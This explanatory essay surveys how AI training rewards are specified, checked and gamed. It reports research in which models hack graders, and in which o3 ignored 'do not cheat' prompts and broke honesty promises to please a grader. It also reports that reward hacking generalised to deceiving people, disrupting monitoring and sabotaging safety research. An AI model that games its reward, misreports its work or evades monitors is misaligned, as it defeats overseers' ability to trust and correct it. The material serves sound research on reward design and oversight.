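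*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) avoided this limitation by planting 100 errors in research papers. The best single model, GPT-5.5, caught 71. All the general-purpose models together caught 91, and adding specialised review systems raised the total to 93. Combining different evaluators is therefore a promising way to keep up with more capable agents. But nobody had trained an agent to get errors past these reviewers. An agent rewarded for passing their review could learn to make errors like the seven they all missed.

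People who work with a judge model may also fail to act on the mistakes they notice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos and then saw a judge's output, which contained deliberate errors. They caught 44 percent of the errors. They revised 21 percent of their ratings where the judge was wrong and 17 percent where it was right. Both the judge's errors and its good advice therefore had few chances to affect the final ratings.

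Updating an evaluator and an agent together can also make both worse. The Qwen Team recommends updating them together, and using one model for both would take the fewest resources. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) tried this by training a model on the grades it gave its own answers. Such a model can raise its reward by giving better answers or by grading more leniently. In one run, the measured reward rose while accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 73.9 to 55.1 percent in 400 steps. This fits Moya and colleagues' result, since the model had no outside information about which answers were correct.

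*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, suggests detecting this kind of drift by scoring the agent's attempts with both the verifier used in training and several others the agent has never encountered. A high score from the training verifier alone is a sign that the agent has learned to satisfy that verifier without getting better at the task. This works as long as the other verifiers don't miss the same errors as the training verifier.

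### Where checking stays cheap

Mathematical proof is the clearest case in which a stronger agent doesn't need a stronger evaluator. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. The result of the check doesn't depend on how clever the agent was, how long it searched, or how persuasively it writes. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such systems with research agents that depend on a model's opinion of their results. People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches what they mean, but they can do this once per theorem rather than for every attempt.

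Programs can have proofs too. For the median task from earlier, a proof could show that the function returns the correct median for every list of numbers, which would rule out the version that stores answers. It wouldn't rule out the version that reorders the user's list unless the specification also required the list to stay unchanged.

An agent can also game a formal verifier that rewards it. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) points out that an agent can tell the verifier to assume what it was supposed to prove. The designers guarded against such tricks and gave the agent partial credit for each part of a proof it completed. The agent resolved 72.5 percent of unfamiliar software issues, up from 59.6 percent, as measured by tests it couldn't see.

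Partial credit makes the reward easier to learn from but less exact. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gave some credit to programs that compiled but had no valid proof. The reward rose quickly in training, but this alone didn't show that the model had become better at proving programs correct.

*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that when agents surpass their reviewers, people should check the specifications and design decisions instead of every change to the code. There are far fewer of these, and they are short and change less often, so checking them could take much less work. But this approach makes it more important to write the specification correctly, which Russell and colleagues noted is often harder than writing correct code.

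Most work has no such specification. Ordinary tests take little effort for a small function but cover less of a large program, as Zhao and colleagues found with longer tasks. For a research paper, an evaluator may have to repeat the experiments, look for results the agent left out, and check whether someone has already published the idea. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83 percent released their code, but only 38 percent released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Only 38 percent reported any method for checking that their ideas were new. As with Christiano's copied drawing, an agent can borrow an idea from a single paper, while the evaluator may have to search the whole literature to find that paper.

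## Whether agents that understand intent make objectives easier to specify

Checking work requires some statement of what it should achieve, and language models have made that statement much easier to write. The reward for the robot arm that flipped its Lego block had one geometric condition but needed three. Today a designer could write "stack the red block on the blue one", because language models have already learned what stacking involves. The instruction for the median function didn't require leaving the user's list in its original order, but a good coding model may well do so anyway, since programmers generally treat reordering somebody's data as a mistake.

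This is the best reason to expect specification to get easier. A message only has to contain what its recipient doesn't already know. Let $K(g)$ be the length of the shortest complete description of an objective $g$, and $K(g \mid M)$ the length of the shortest description that is enough for a model $M$. For everyday objectives,

$$K(g \mid M) \ll K(g)$$

and the difference grows as models learn more about the world. The kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness seemed to need more and more rules to protect utensils, pets and children. A language model told to keep the kitchen clean needs none of them spelled out, so tasks can become more complex while the instructions stay short. A judge model can grade the result against the same sentence. Zhao and colleagues' finding that stronger models passed more held-out tests also fits this view, since those tests checked what the specification asked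 for and the visible tests left out.

### The dispute over GPT-4

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) made this case using OpenAI's GPT-4. He addressed it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of MIRI, whose circle had long illustrated the dangers of AI with stories about wishes that go wrong. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, someone wishes their mother were further from the centre of a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. GPT-4 rarely made such mistakes. It generally did what its users meant, and it could tell good outcomes from bad ones almost as well as an average person.

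Barnett's claim concerned what MIRI called value identification, which he took to mean having an explicit function that scores outcomes roughly as people would. This requires more than a model that understands human values, because such a model might give deceptive answers about them or none at all. GPT-4 gave its judgments when asked, so developers could soon ask a successor whether an outcome was good and use its answer as the score. Barnett thought matching ordinary human judgment was a fair standard, since Yudkowsky's essay had described the problem as capturing the judgments a person would make.

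Yudkowsky replied that he had never doubted a superintelligence could predict what people approve of. He argued that the hard part is getting an objective into an AI's preferences, and that this is harder when the objective is complicated, even if the AI can describe it perfectly. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual-motion machine, because neither improvement addresses the obstacle.

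Soares also disputed the claim about specification, arguing that a model's ability to answer ethical questions as well as a person does not give us an objective that is safe to optimise very hard. A powerful system aimed at GPT-4's concept of "moral" would seek the outcomes that best fit that concept, including some that only look good. GPT-4's judgment would then be another proxy, reliable on ordinary cases but untested on the extreme ones that optimisation favours.

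Another critic pointed out that a short program could just as easily dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good, but nobody would think it had solved the problem. A defender of Barnett's view answered that people on the phone are slow and lack context, while a language model can draw on the agent's own knowledge at every decision. This answer is persuasive for reward functions, because a developer can consult a judge model a million times during training, far more often than they could consult people.

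The two sides agreed on more than the tone of the debate suggested.

| Problem | Barnett | Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger |
|---|---|---|
| Getting an AI to know what people value | MIRI never claimed this was the hard part | Easy for a superintelligence, though it came earlier than they expected |
| Getting a usable statement of those values | Nearly solved, to the standard of an average person | A real problem, but the smaller one, and ordinary judgments are not enough |
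| Getting an AI to pursue them | GPT-4 doesn't settle this | Most of the difficulty |

Soares put the last problem at 80 percent or more of the total. He also thought the answer to the second was probably to point an AI at people's judgment indirectly instead of listing their values, which is close to what Barnett proposed. Yudkowsky counted the central role of language models as a small reason for optimism and the opacity of neural networks as a large reason for pessimism. A year later, Barnett stood by his argument but regretted his careless wording. He restated his main point as an observation about behaviour, that language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them and do not pursue a literal reading to extremes.

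Part of the disagreement arises because "human values" can mean either what people say when asked or what they would endorse after long reflection. A reward for repairing software requires only the first, so Barnett's evidence holds for most current agents, and stating their objectives has become easier. Soares's objection matters much more for a system powerful enough to reshape the world.

An agent may not learn the intended objective even if that objective is easy to state. Another participant in the debate pointed out that a better model of the world shortens the description of every goal, including the wrong ones. Suppose that training picks among the goals that fit the data with probability proportional to $2^{-K(g \mid M)}$, where $K(g \mid M)$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of goal $g$ given world model $M$. To use invented numbers, a weak model might need 1,000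 bits to describe the intended objective and 990 bits to describe "whatever the grader approves of". The odds then favour the second goal by $2^{10}$, or about 1,000 to 1. A much stronger model might need only 20 bits and 10 bits, but the odds would be the same because the difference is still 10 bits. The intended objective could turn out to be the simpler one, but a short description doesn't by itself make an agent more likely to adopt it.

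Bensinger explained the asymmetry by saying that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad preferences. An AI with false beliefs about chemistry makes bad predictions about it, whereas one that doesn't care about people can still be an excellent chemist. A critic replied that training can penalise bad preferences too, since developers choose what to reward. That is true, but training penalises only what the verifier scores badly. If the verifier rewards a hack, training pushes the agent away from the intended objective, however well the agent understands it.

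### How written principles become a reward

Developers have meanwhile begun to write objectives as prose. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls it a "formal framework", but it is formal only in the sense of being official. It does not give each answer a numerical score, as a reward function would.

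OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI said it made the change because more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI removed much of the detailed guidance on style and added a section on using context, such as earlier conversations, to work out what people want. A "chain of command" still settles which instructions apply when they conflict. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

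To train on such a document, a developer has to turn it into examples or scores. The 2022 version of Anthropic's constitutional AI does both. The model drafts an answer, criticises it using a principle from a written list (the constitution), and rewrites it. The developer then trains the model to imitate the rewritten answers. Next, a model reads pairs of answers and picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle. These choices replace some of the human comparisons used to train a reward model, which then scores answers during reinforcement learning.

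The agent therefore trains on a model's reading of the principles, and two kinds of error can enter. Let $r^*$ be the true value of an answer, $r_D$ the score it would get from a perfect application of the document, and $\tilde r$ the reward it actually gets. Then

$$\tilde r - r^* = (\tilde r - r_D) + (r_D - r^*)$$

The first term on the right is the error in applying the document, and the second is the error in the document itself. Models that understand language better should reduce the first error on ordinary answers, and may also reduce the second by helping the authors find gaps in the document.

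Rogero recounts an example of the first error. OpenAI wanted to offer a "Nerdy" personality and built a reward model to encourage it. The reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures than to similar answers that didn't. Models trained on these scores mentioned creatures more often, and OpenAI used some of their answers to train later models, which strengthened the habit. The error was in the reward derived from the instruction, which was itself clear enough. Most people know that a nerdy personality doesn't require goblins, and OpenAI could probably have confirmed this by asking a language model.

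The documents also leave hard cases to judgment. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to get every test passing by the evening and goes offline, and the agent then finds a test that contradicts the written requirements. To be faithful to the user's intent, the agent might correct the test, because the user presumably wants working software. To respect human agency, it might leave the decision to the user, who would then miss the deadline. The five values don't determine which choice is right. In training, whatever scores the agent's choice determines which one is rewarded, so a judge model's opinions about hard cases become part of the objective even though nobody wrote them down.

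In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old one and found most of the line edits to be improvements. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't show what to do in difficult cases. This matters for training, as it did with the boat-race courses that all ran north, because an example in which every value favours the same answer cannot teach a model which value should win when they conflict.

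According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, OpenAI said its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Spec and that it is exploring new training methods to help them learn the principles. An objective written in prose has a clear advantage over a reward model's billions of numbers because outsiders such as Mowshowitz can read it and point out what is missing.

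### Telling a model not to cheat

Understanding intent is enough only if a model that knows a shortcut is unwanted also avoids it when asked. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) tested this by giving OpenAI's o3 a task about speeding up a program, with one of four instructions added to the prompt. METR ran each version 20 times and counted how often the model's first response described a plan to hack the reward.

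| Instruction added to the task | Runs with a plan to hack (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95 |
| Do not cheat | 80 |
| Do not reward hack | 70 |
| The script will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70 |

With so few runs, the difference between 95 and 70 percent could be due to chance, so the table doesn't show that any of the instructions made hacking more likely. But under every prompt, most runs contained a plan to hack.

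o3 seems to have known that such plans went against the user's intention. When METR asked it whether one it had produced on another task followed the user's intention, it answered no all ten times. The agent steering the boat in CoastRunners, by contrast, had no concept of a race. People who attempted METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score highly, but METR knew of only one case in which a person hacked in the same way.

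The rates of 70 to 95 percent apply to one task on which o3 was especially prone to hacking. Across HCAST, a broader set of tasks, METR found reward hacking in only 0.7 percent of runs, though it may have missed some. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, where the model could read the whole scoring function. On some tasks, o3 reliably said that its hacks were what the user wanted. METR added that o3 may have recognised the Alzheimer's story as contrived and might act differently if it believed the stakes were real.

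Later models have responded more to instructions, and strict prompts sharply reduced cheating in both Kouremetis's cybersecurity tests and *ImpossibleBench*. Hoang's chess experiment suggests that some apparent disobedience is a misunderstanding of the instruction. Rogero cites Thaman's finding that 72 percent of hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, which often treated the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Clearer instructions can fix errors like these, but they probably can't fix the behaviour of models that cheated even when Kouremetis listed the forbidden methods.

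### Whether the agent serves the user or the grader

Behaviour alone usually can't show what an agent is trying to do. If the grader rewards what the user wants, an agent that tries to satisfy the user and one that tries to satisfy the grader will act the same way. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

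The researchers trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as company memos, news articles and academic papers. These described what the grader and other parties wanted, but never how AI models responded, so a model couldn't copy behaviour it had read about. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been easier, but capable models can recognise this as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 did so and wrote its code in the style the user preferred.

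For each comparison they made two copies of a model. One copy read that the grader prefers, say, double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones, and the other copy read the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If $R_1$ is the share of programs with double quotes from the first copy and $R_2$ the share from the second, the measure of reward-seeking is

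$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive value means the model favors the grader. The formula uses log-odds because a habit that already appears in 98 percent of programs can rise by at most 2 percentage points.

The two parties' preferences must conflict. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference, and models assumed that the others shared it. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must want to follow the law, and adopted the style. To check the final method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model was trained to please.

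They then applied it to snapshots of o3 from a training run focused only on capability, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the later snapshots sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. Comparisons that didn't involve the grader changed little. The trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others.

Choices about quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model promised a supervisor that it would be honest, then faced a coding task it could complete only by breaking that promise. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other version swapped these preferences.

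| Snapshot of o3 | Promise broken when the grader rewards completion (%) | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty (%) | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 | 24 | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87 | 9 | 4.2 |

The late snapshot followed the grader in both versions, even when OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. It was mostly honest when it read that the grader rewards honesty, but it broke promises at close to its usual rate when it read that the grader rewards completion. So without being told either, it already behaved much as if it believed that graders reward completion over honesty.

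This result counts against the hope that understanding intent will replace a correct reward. The late snapshot could tell what OpenAI's leadership wanted, but it did what it thought would score well, even though its reasoning sometimes acknowledged the conflict. The result also shows how much a correct reward could achieve, since the same model kept its promises 91 percent of the time when it believed that the grader valued honesty. The behaviour of such an agent depends on its beliefs about the grader, and is hard to predict when it believes no grader is present.

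The experiment covered mostly coding tasks, and Højmark and colleagues note that an unnoticed difference between the sets of documents could have favoured one party. Their snapshots of o3 also lacked the safety training that a released model receives, and o3 is now an old model. Results for newer models are less direct. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even though the prompt hadn't mentioned grading and the model hadn't written about it. Anthropic also found that Claude Fable 5 represented easily hackable environments differently from others. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which suggests that attending to the grader had helped it score.

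### Why more varied training may not help

When an agent learns to go north instead of finishing the race, the usual fix is to add training courses that run in other directions. Højmark and colleagues argue that this may not work against reward-seeking, because an agent that works out what the grader rewards scores well in almost any environment.

Suppose an agent trains in 100 environments. In 97 of them the reward matches what the designers want, and in the other three only a hack earns full marks. An agent that tries to do what the designers want gets full marks in 97 environments, while one that tries to satisfy the grader gets them in all 100. A trick that works in only one environment, such as circling three targets in a lagoon, succeeds in just 1 percent of attempts, so greater variety makes such tricks less useful, but it doesn't reduce the advantage of satisfying the grader. If the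 designers add 900 environments with the same rate of error, the first agent gets full marks in 970 environments and the second in all 1,000.

Repairing every faulty reward would remove the advantage, but not a habit the agent had already learned. Both agents would then earn full marks everywhere, so training on those scores could not favour one over the other. The example assumes that the agent can always work out what the grader will reward. Weak agents can't, which is one reason to expect the problem to grow with capability. Serving the designers is also a general strategy, so training is less likely to favour the alternative when developers make fewer errors in their rewards.

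### Giving permission to hack

According to Rogero's summary of November 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, a model that learned to hack its rewards also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this misbehaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. Højmark and colleagues found a related effect in an open model trained to hack tests. It shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

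Anthropic had more success with inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model could still hack, but the hacking generalised less to other kinds of misbehaviour. A plausible explanation is that a permitted hack is a way of following instructions, so rewarding it doesn't teach the model to defy them. Rogero notes that the reasons are still poorly understood.

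The following table uses the median task to show what the permission changes. In each row, the agent submits the same function, which returns stored answers to the three visible tests and earns a reward of 1.

| Instruction during training | Reward | What the reward reinforces |
|---|---|---|
| Write a function that returns the median | 1 | Faking the requested work |
| Write anything that passes these tests; shortcuts are fine | 1 | Doing what the instruction allows |
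| Write a function that returns the median, and do not cheat | 1 | Breaking an explicit rule |

The same point follows from Wang and colleagues' definition of misspecification, which compares the reward $\tilde r(x, y)$ with the true value $r^*(x, y)$ for a given task $x$, where the task includes the instruction. Designers usually try to correct $\tilde r$, but inoculation prompting instead changes $x$ so that the behaviour the reward already favours becomes acceptable. The instruction is therefore part of the specification, and the same three tests can be a sound reward under one instruction and a harmful one under another.

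By this reasoning, adding "do not cheat" to a training environment could do harm if the verifier still rewards cheating, because the agent would learn that it can ignore such instructions. This might be one reason o3 ignored METR's prompts, though METR didn't test it. A ban is safer when the verifier can detect violations. But if a monitor's verdict is part of the reward, the agent may learn to hack in ways the monitor misses. METR suggests using the monitor to find exploits and then fixing the scoring function, without penalising the agent. This suits inoculation prompting, which gives the agent less reason to hide its hacks and so makes the exploits easier to find and fix.

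An agent given permission to hack still practises hacking, and it doesn't learn the real task in attempts where it takes a shortcut. Rogero also cites research by Dubiński and colleagues, who found that common remedies can hide the wider misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it. The researchers at Anthropic recommended inoculation prompting as one of several layers of defence. A designer who uses it has to decide, for each environment, whether the instruction describes what the verifier rewards. That requires finding the verifier's errors, or at least suspecting where they are, so a well-chosen instruction can limit the damage from a faulty reward, but the designer still has to examine the reward.

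## Reward functions written or learned by machines

A language model that understands what people want from a task might be able to write the reward for it. Machines already produce rewards in three ways. A program can infer the objective from what people do, including from the imperfect rewards they write. It can learn a reward model from people's judgments. A language model can also write the reward directly, as code, a rubric or a training environment.

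### Inferring the objective from an imperfect reward

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone doing a task and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour would be nearly optimal. This avoids the need to write a reward function by hand, but it requires someone to demonstrate the task well, which is expensive and sometimes impossible.

In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues treat a written reward as evidence about what its designer wants, not as the definition of it. In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think about lava when she tests the robot, so her reward doesn't penalise it. A robot that follows the reward literally will drive through lava whenever that is the shortest route.

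Their robot assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the places they had in mind. It first works out how Alice's reward would make it behave on her test map, and records how much grass, dirt and so on it would cross, as a list of averages $\tilde\phi$. It then assigns each candidate $w$ for the true reward a probability

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

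Here $\tilde w$ is the reward Alice wrote, $\tilde M$ is her test map, $P(w)$ is the robot's initial belief and $\beta$ is how good a designer the robot assumes she is. The term $\tilde Z(w)$ adjusts for how well the other rewards she could have written would have done when judged by $w$. No route on the test map crosses lava, so lava's value doesn't affect the result. The robot learns that Alice dislikes grass but remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

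Suppose each step reduces the robot's reward by 1, and the robot can take a 6-step route across two lava cells or a 10-step route around them. It considers three values for a lava cell equally likely.

| True value of a lava cell | Total for the short route | Total for the long route |
|---|---|---|
| +20 | 34 | −10 |
| 0 | −6 | −10 |
| −20 | −46 | −10 |

The short route averages −6, so a robot that maximised its average reward would still cross the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot plan for the worst plausible case, in which the long route scores −10 and the short one −46. In simple simulated maps, this robot reliably avoided lava that its designer had forgotten. It did less well when it could identify terrain only through a classifier that had not been trained on lava. Unlike this cautious robot, the late snapshot of o3 sided with its grader.

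A robot that avoids everything its designer didn't foresee will also avoid good things, such as an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the main solution to be asking the designer follow-up questions. Their method also needs the candidate rewards to include the true one, or something close to it. Their candidates were weighted sums of known features, which can reasonably describe preferences over four kinds of terrain but not what makes a radiology report good. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) built on the method by letting designers write a separate reward for each environment and having a program combine them. This made the designers' work easier, but they still had to write the rewards.

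### Learning a reward from comparisons

A reward model can learn from people's comparisons of answers, without a demonstration or a formula. Suppose an untrained reward model scores answer A at 0.2 and answer B at 0.5. It then predicts a 43 percent chance that an annotator will prefer A. If the annotator does prefer A, training adjusts the model to raise A's score and lower B's. After many thousands of comparisons, the model can score answers that nobody has judged.

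Learning a reward function means collecting judgments from people or another model instead of writing conditions. The judges' blind spots still become part of the reward, and optimizing too hard for that reward can still lower the true quality of the answers.

### Language models that write reward code

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) was an early system in which a language model did most of a reward designer's work. It gave GPT-4 a description of a simulated robot task and the simulator's source code, but not the existing reward, and then worked in repeated rounds.

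1. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate rewards as short Python programs. Each is a combination of components, such as one for turning an object the right way and another for keeping the fingertips close to it.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each candidate that runs.
3. A measure of success, called the fitness function, scores each trained policy.
4. The system keeps the best reward and writes a summary of how its components and the fitness score changed during training.
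5. GPT-4 reads the summary and writes 16 revised rewards. It might change a weight, replace a component that stayed flat, or add a new one.

The researchers ran five searches per task, each with five rounds, for a total of 400 candidate rewards. GPT-4 took the expert's place in the usual trial-and-error process of reward design.

The researchers who designed the tasks also wrote the human rewards in the comparison. Eureka's rewards matched or beat the human-written ones on 24 of 29 tasks, and the average improvement was 52 percent. The training settings favoured the human rewards, because earlier researchers had tuned the settings for them. When GPT-4 saw only the fitness score, without the summaries, the normalised score fell by 28.6 percent on average across nine of the tasks. Some of the best rewards were negatively correlated with the human ones, so GPT-4 wasn't just copying what an expert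 would write.

In symbols, Eureka searches for the reward

$$R^* \in \arg\max_R \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\big]$$

where $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ is the policy that results from training on $R$ in environment $M$, and $F$ is the fitness function. Someone has to supply $F$. For many of the tasks it was simply whether the robot had succeeded. Eureka therefore automated reward shaping and left the choice of objective to people. Any mistake in $F$ passes into the rewards it selects. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) describes this as a serious limitation, because Eureka cannot define what good performance is.

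Ma and colleagues had seen the problem themselves when they taught a simulated humanoid to run using a person's written comments in place of the automatic summary. A large majority of the 20 people shown videos preferred this humanoid's gait to that of the one trained on Eureka's best automatic reward, even though it ran a little slower. The viewers cared about how safe and stable the gait looked as well as how fast it was.

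### The successors to Eureka

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme and elsewhere, compared six methods of this kind on 21 simulated robot tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward. In one round of Eureka on a button-pressing task, the model wrote eight rewards that all ran without errors. The policy trained on the best one succeeded 89 percent of the time, and the policy trained on the worst never succeeded. Even a strong model therefore can't reliably predict from the code alone which reward will work, and most of the improvement comes from testing.

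The most important difference between the methods is whether they receive the benchmark's score during the search, as Eureka does. RDA instead gives a vision-language model (a model that can interpret images) frames from the robot's attempts and has it estimate how much of the task the robot completed. ERA-U, a version of RDA with a few simple improvements, came second of eight methods overall, ahead of Eureka, although it never received the benchmark score while designing a reward. This weakens the objection that people have to supply a numerical measure for every task, since a sentence describing the task was enough.

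People's measures still had an indirect influence, because the researchers used benchmark scores on four tasks to choose ERA-U from 24 configurations. ERA-U kept its rank when they left those tasks out of the comparison, so someone may need to supply a score for only a few tasks. But the method is only as reliable as the model that judges the frames. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of thirteen such judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.77 on robot manipulation, where guessing gives 0.5.

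Two of the BIRD benchmark's researchers also watched recordings of the trained robots and rated whether each had completed its task and whether it had done so in the way they expected. The table shows how closely their completion ratings followed the benchmark's score, where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking.

| Tasks | Correlation with the benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Meta-World (pressing buttons, opening drawers) | 0.78 |
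| Assistax (helping a patient) | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (walking, crawling) | 0.26 |

Nine of the 67 trained humanoid policies earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned a similar reward, so the fault was in the benchmark's human-written reward. A robot meant to scratch a patient's itch also scored well, though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

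Nobody watching the video could have read off that force, and a model would have the same difficulty. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* recommends giving judges the measurements that matter, such as speed or contact force, but someone has to know which ones matter. In the same study, a judge model scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and the researchers discovered this only by looking at the clips. The study had two raters, both authors, and is too small to establish how often such failures occur. But it shows that Claude Opus 5, a far stronger model than the GPT-4 of 2023, could still produce high-scoring rewards for behaviour nobody wanted.

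### Rubrics written by models

Robot simulators at least report positions and forces. For essays, medical advice and most office work, the reward often comes from a rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula,

$$r(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s(c_k, x, y)$$

where $s(c_k, x, y)$ is the judge model's score for answer $y$ to task $x$ on criterion $c_k$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion. A rubric can therefore fail because a criterion is missing, because a weight is wrong, or because the judge misapplies it.

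*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates the quality of the rubric from the quality of the judging. It uses 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences. Experts wrote a rubric for each task from the instruction alone. Each judge model then picked the better answer without a rubric, with one it had written itself, and with the experts' rubric.

| Judge model | No rubric (%) | Its own rubric (%) | Experts' rubric (%) |
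|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

One task was the question "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". It gives no interest rate, so the experts' rubric required the answer to point this out and ask for one. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic instead, so it favoured an answer that assumed a rate of 3 percent over one that asked for it, and an agent trained on that rubric would learn to make up the rate.

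Writing more rubrics didn't improve GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, which was 48.0 percent with four rubrics and 46.8 percent with 32. The experts' rubrics added 27 points for GPT-4o-mini and 28 for GPT-5.1, so the stronger model didn't clearly need them less. GPT-5.1 could apply the experts' criteria fairly well but often didn't generate them itself, which casts some doubt on the view that models that understand intent can turn a short instruction into a sound reward. However, the pairs were deliberately difficult. In many, the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so judges probably do better on ordinary work. Newer models have also since replaced all four judges.

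More recent methods have narrowed the gap by testing rubrics on sample answers. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) has a model write several rubrics for a task and keep the one that best separates the sample answers. The model then adds criteria for requirements or flaws that the rubric missed and removes shallow criteria. The resulting scores agreed with those from expert rubrics 9 percent better than the best competing method's did. A small model trained on these rubrics also did 4.5 percent better on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, than one trained on rubrics from the strongest competing method. Both figures compare one automated method with another, so they don't show whether the rubrics are as good as an expert's.

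A rubric's ability to separate answers is only a proxy for its quality. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) trained a rubric writer by reinforcement learning and gave it no reward when its rubric scored the two answers equally. Ties on chat tasks fell from 3.5 to 0.9 percent, but the rubrics' agreement with expert rubrics also fell on all six measures, by 3.7 to 9.3 points. The rubric writer had moved from firm rules, which both answers may satisfy, towards graded principles, which almost always separate them.

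Several teams therefore bring in information that the rubric writer can't influence. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) uses one model both to write rubrics and to do the work, so the model could raise its scores by writing rubrics that suit its own answers. To prevent this, the method rewards the rubric writer only when its rubric ranks separately verified successes above failures. For writing, where success can't be verified, *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) trains the rubric writer to find criteria that distinguish experts' texts from the model's. The experts no longer write criteria, but the method still depends on their texts. People also improve rubrics by editing them. In *RUBAS* (2026), which concerns agent safety, the rubric that people had revised was generally stricter than the rubrics written by three models, mainly because people had corrected criteria that were vague or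 too lenient.

### Training environments built by models

A model can also build the rest of a training environment, including the task, the files and the verifier. *SWE-Universe* (2026) uses an agent to turn real software projects into coding tasks. The agent writes a script that should fail on the buggy code and pass on the repaired code. It can meet this requirement without running the program if the script just searches the files for the text of the repair, but such a script would reject any correct repair written differently. Because the agent that writes the reward can hack its own reward in this way, *SWE-Universe* includes a detector that rejects these scripts before use.

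The reliability of machine-written reward functions depends on the field. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote programs to check proposed counterexamples for one set of theorems in algebra and number theory. A mathematically trained author examined 177 of the verdicts and agreed with 173, or 97.7 percent. *SCALECUA* (2026) generated more than 27,000 tasks in which an agent operates ordinary computer programs, and experts agreed with the generated verifiers on 82.5 percent of 160 attempts. Whether a counterexample satisfies the stated conditions is more clear-cut than whether somebody would accept an edited spreadsheet.

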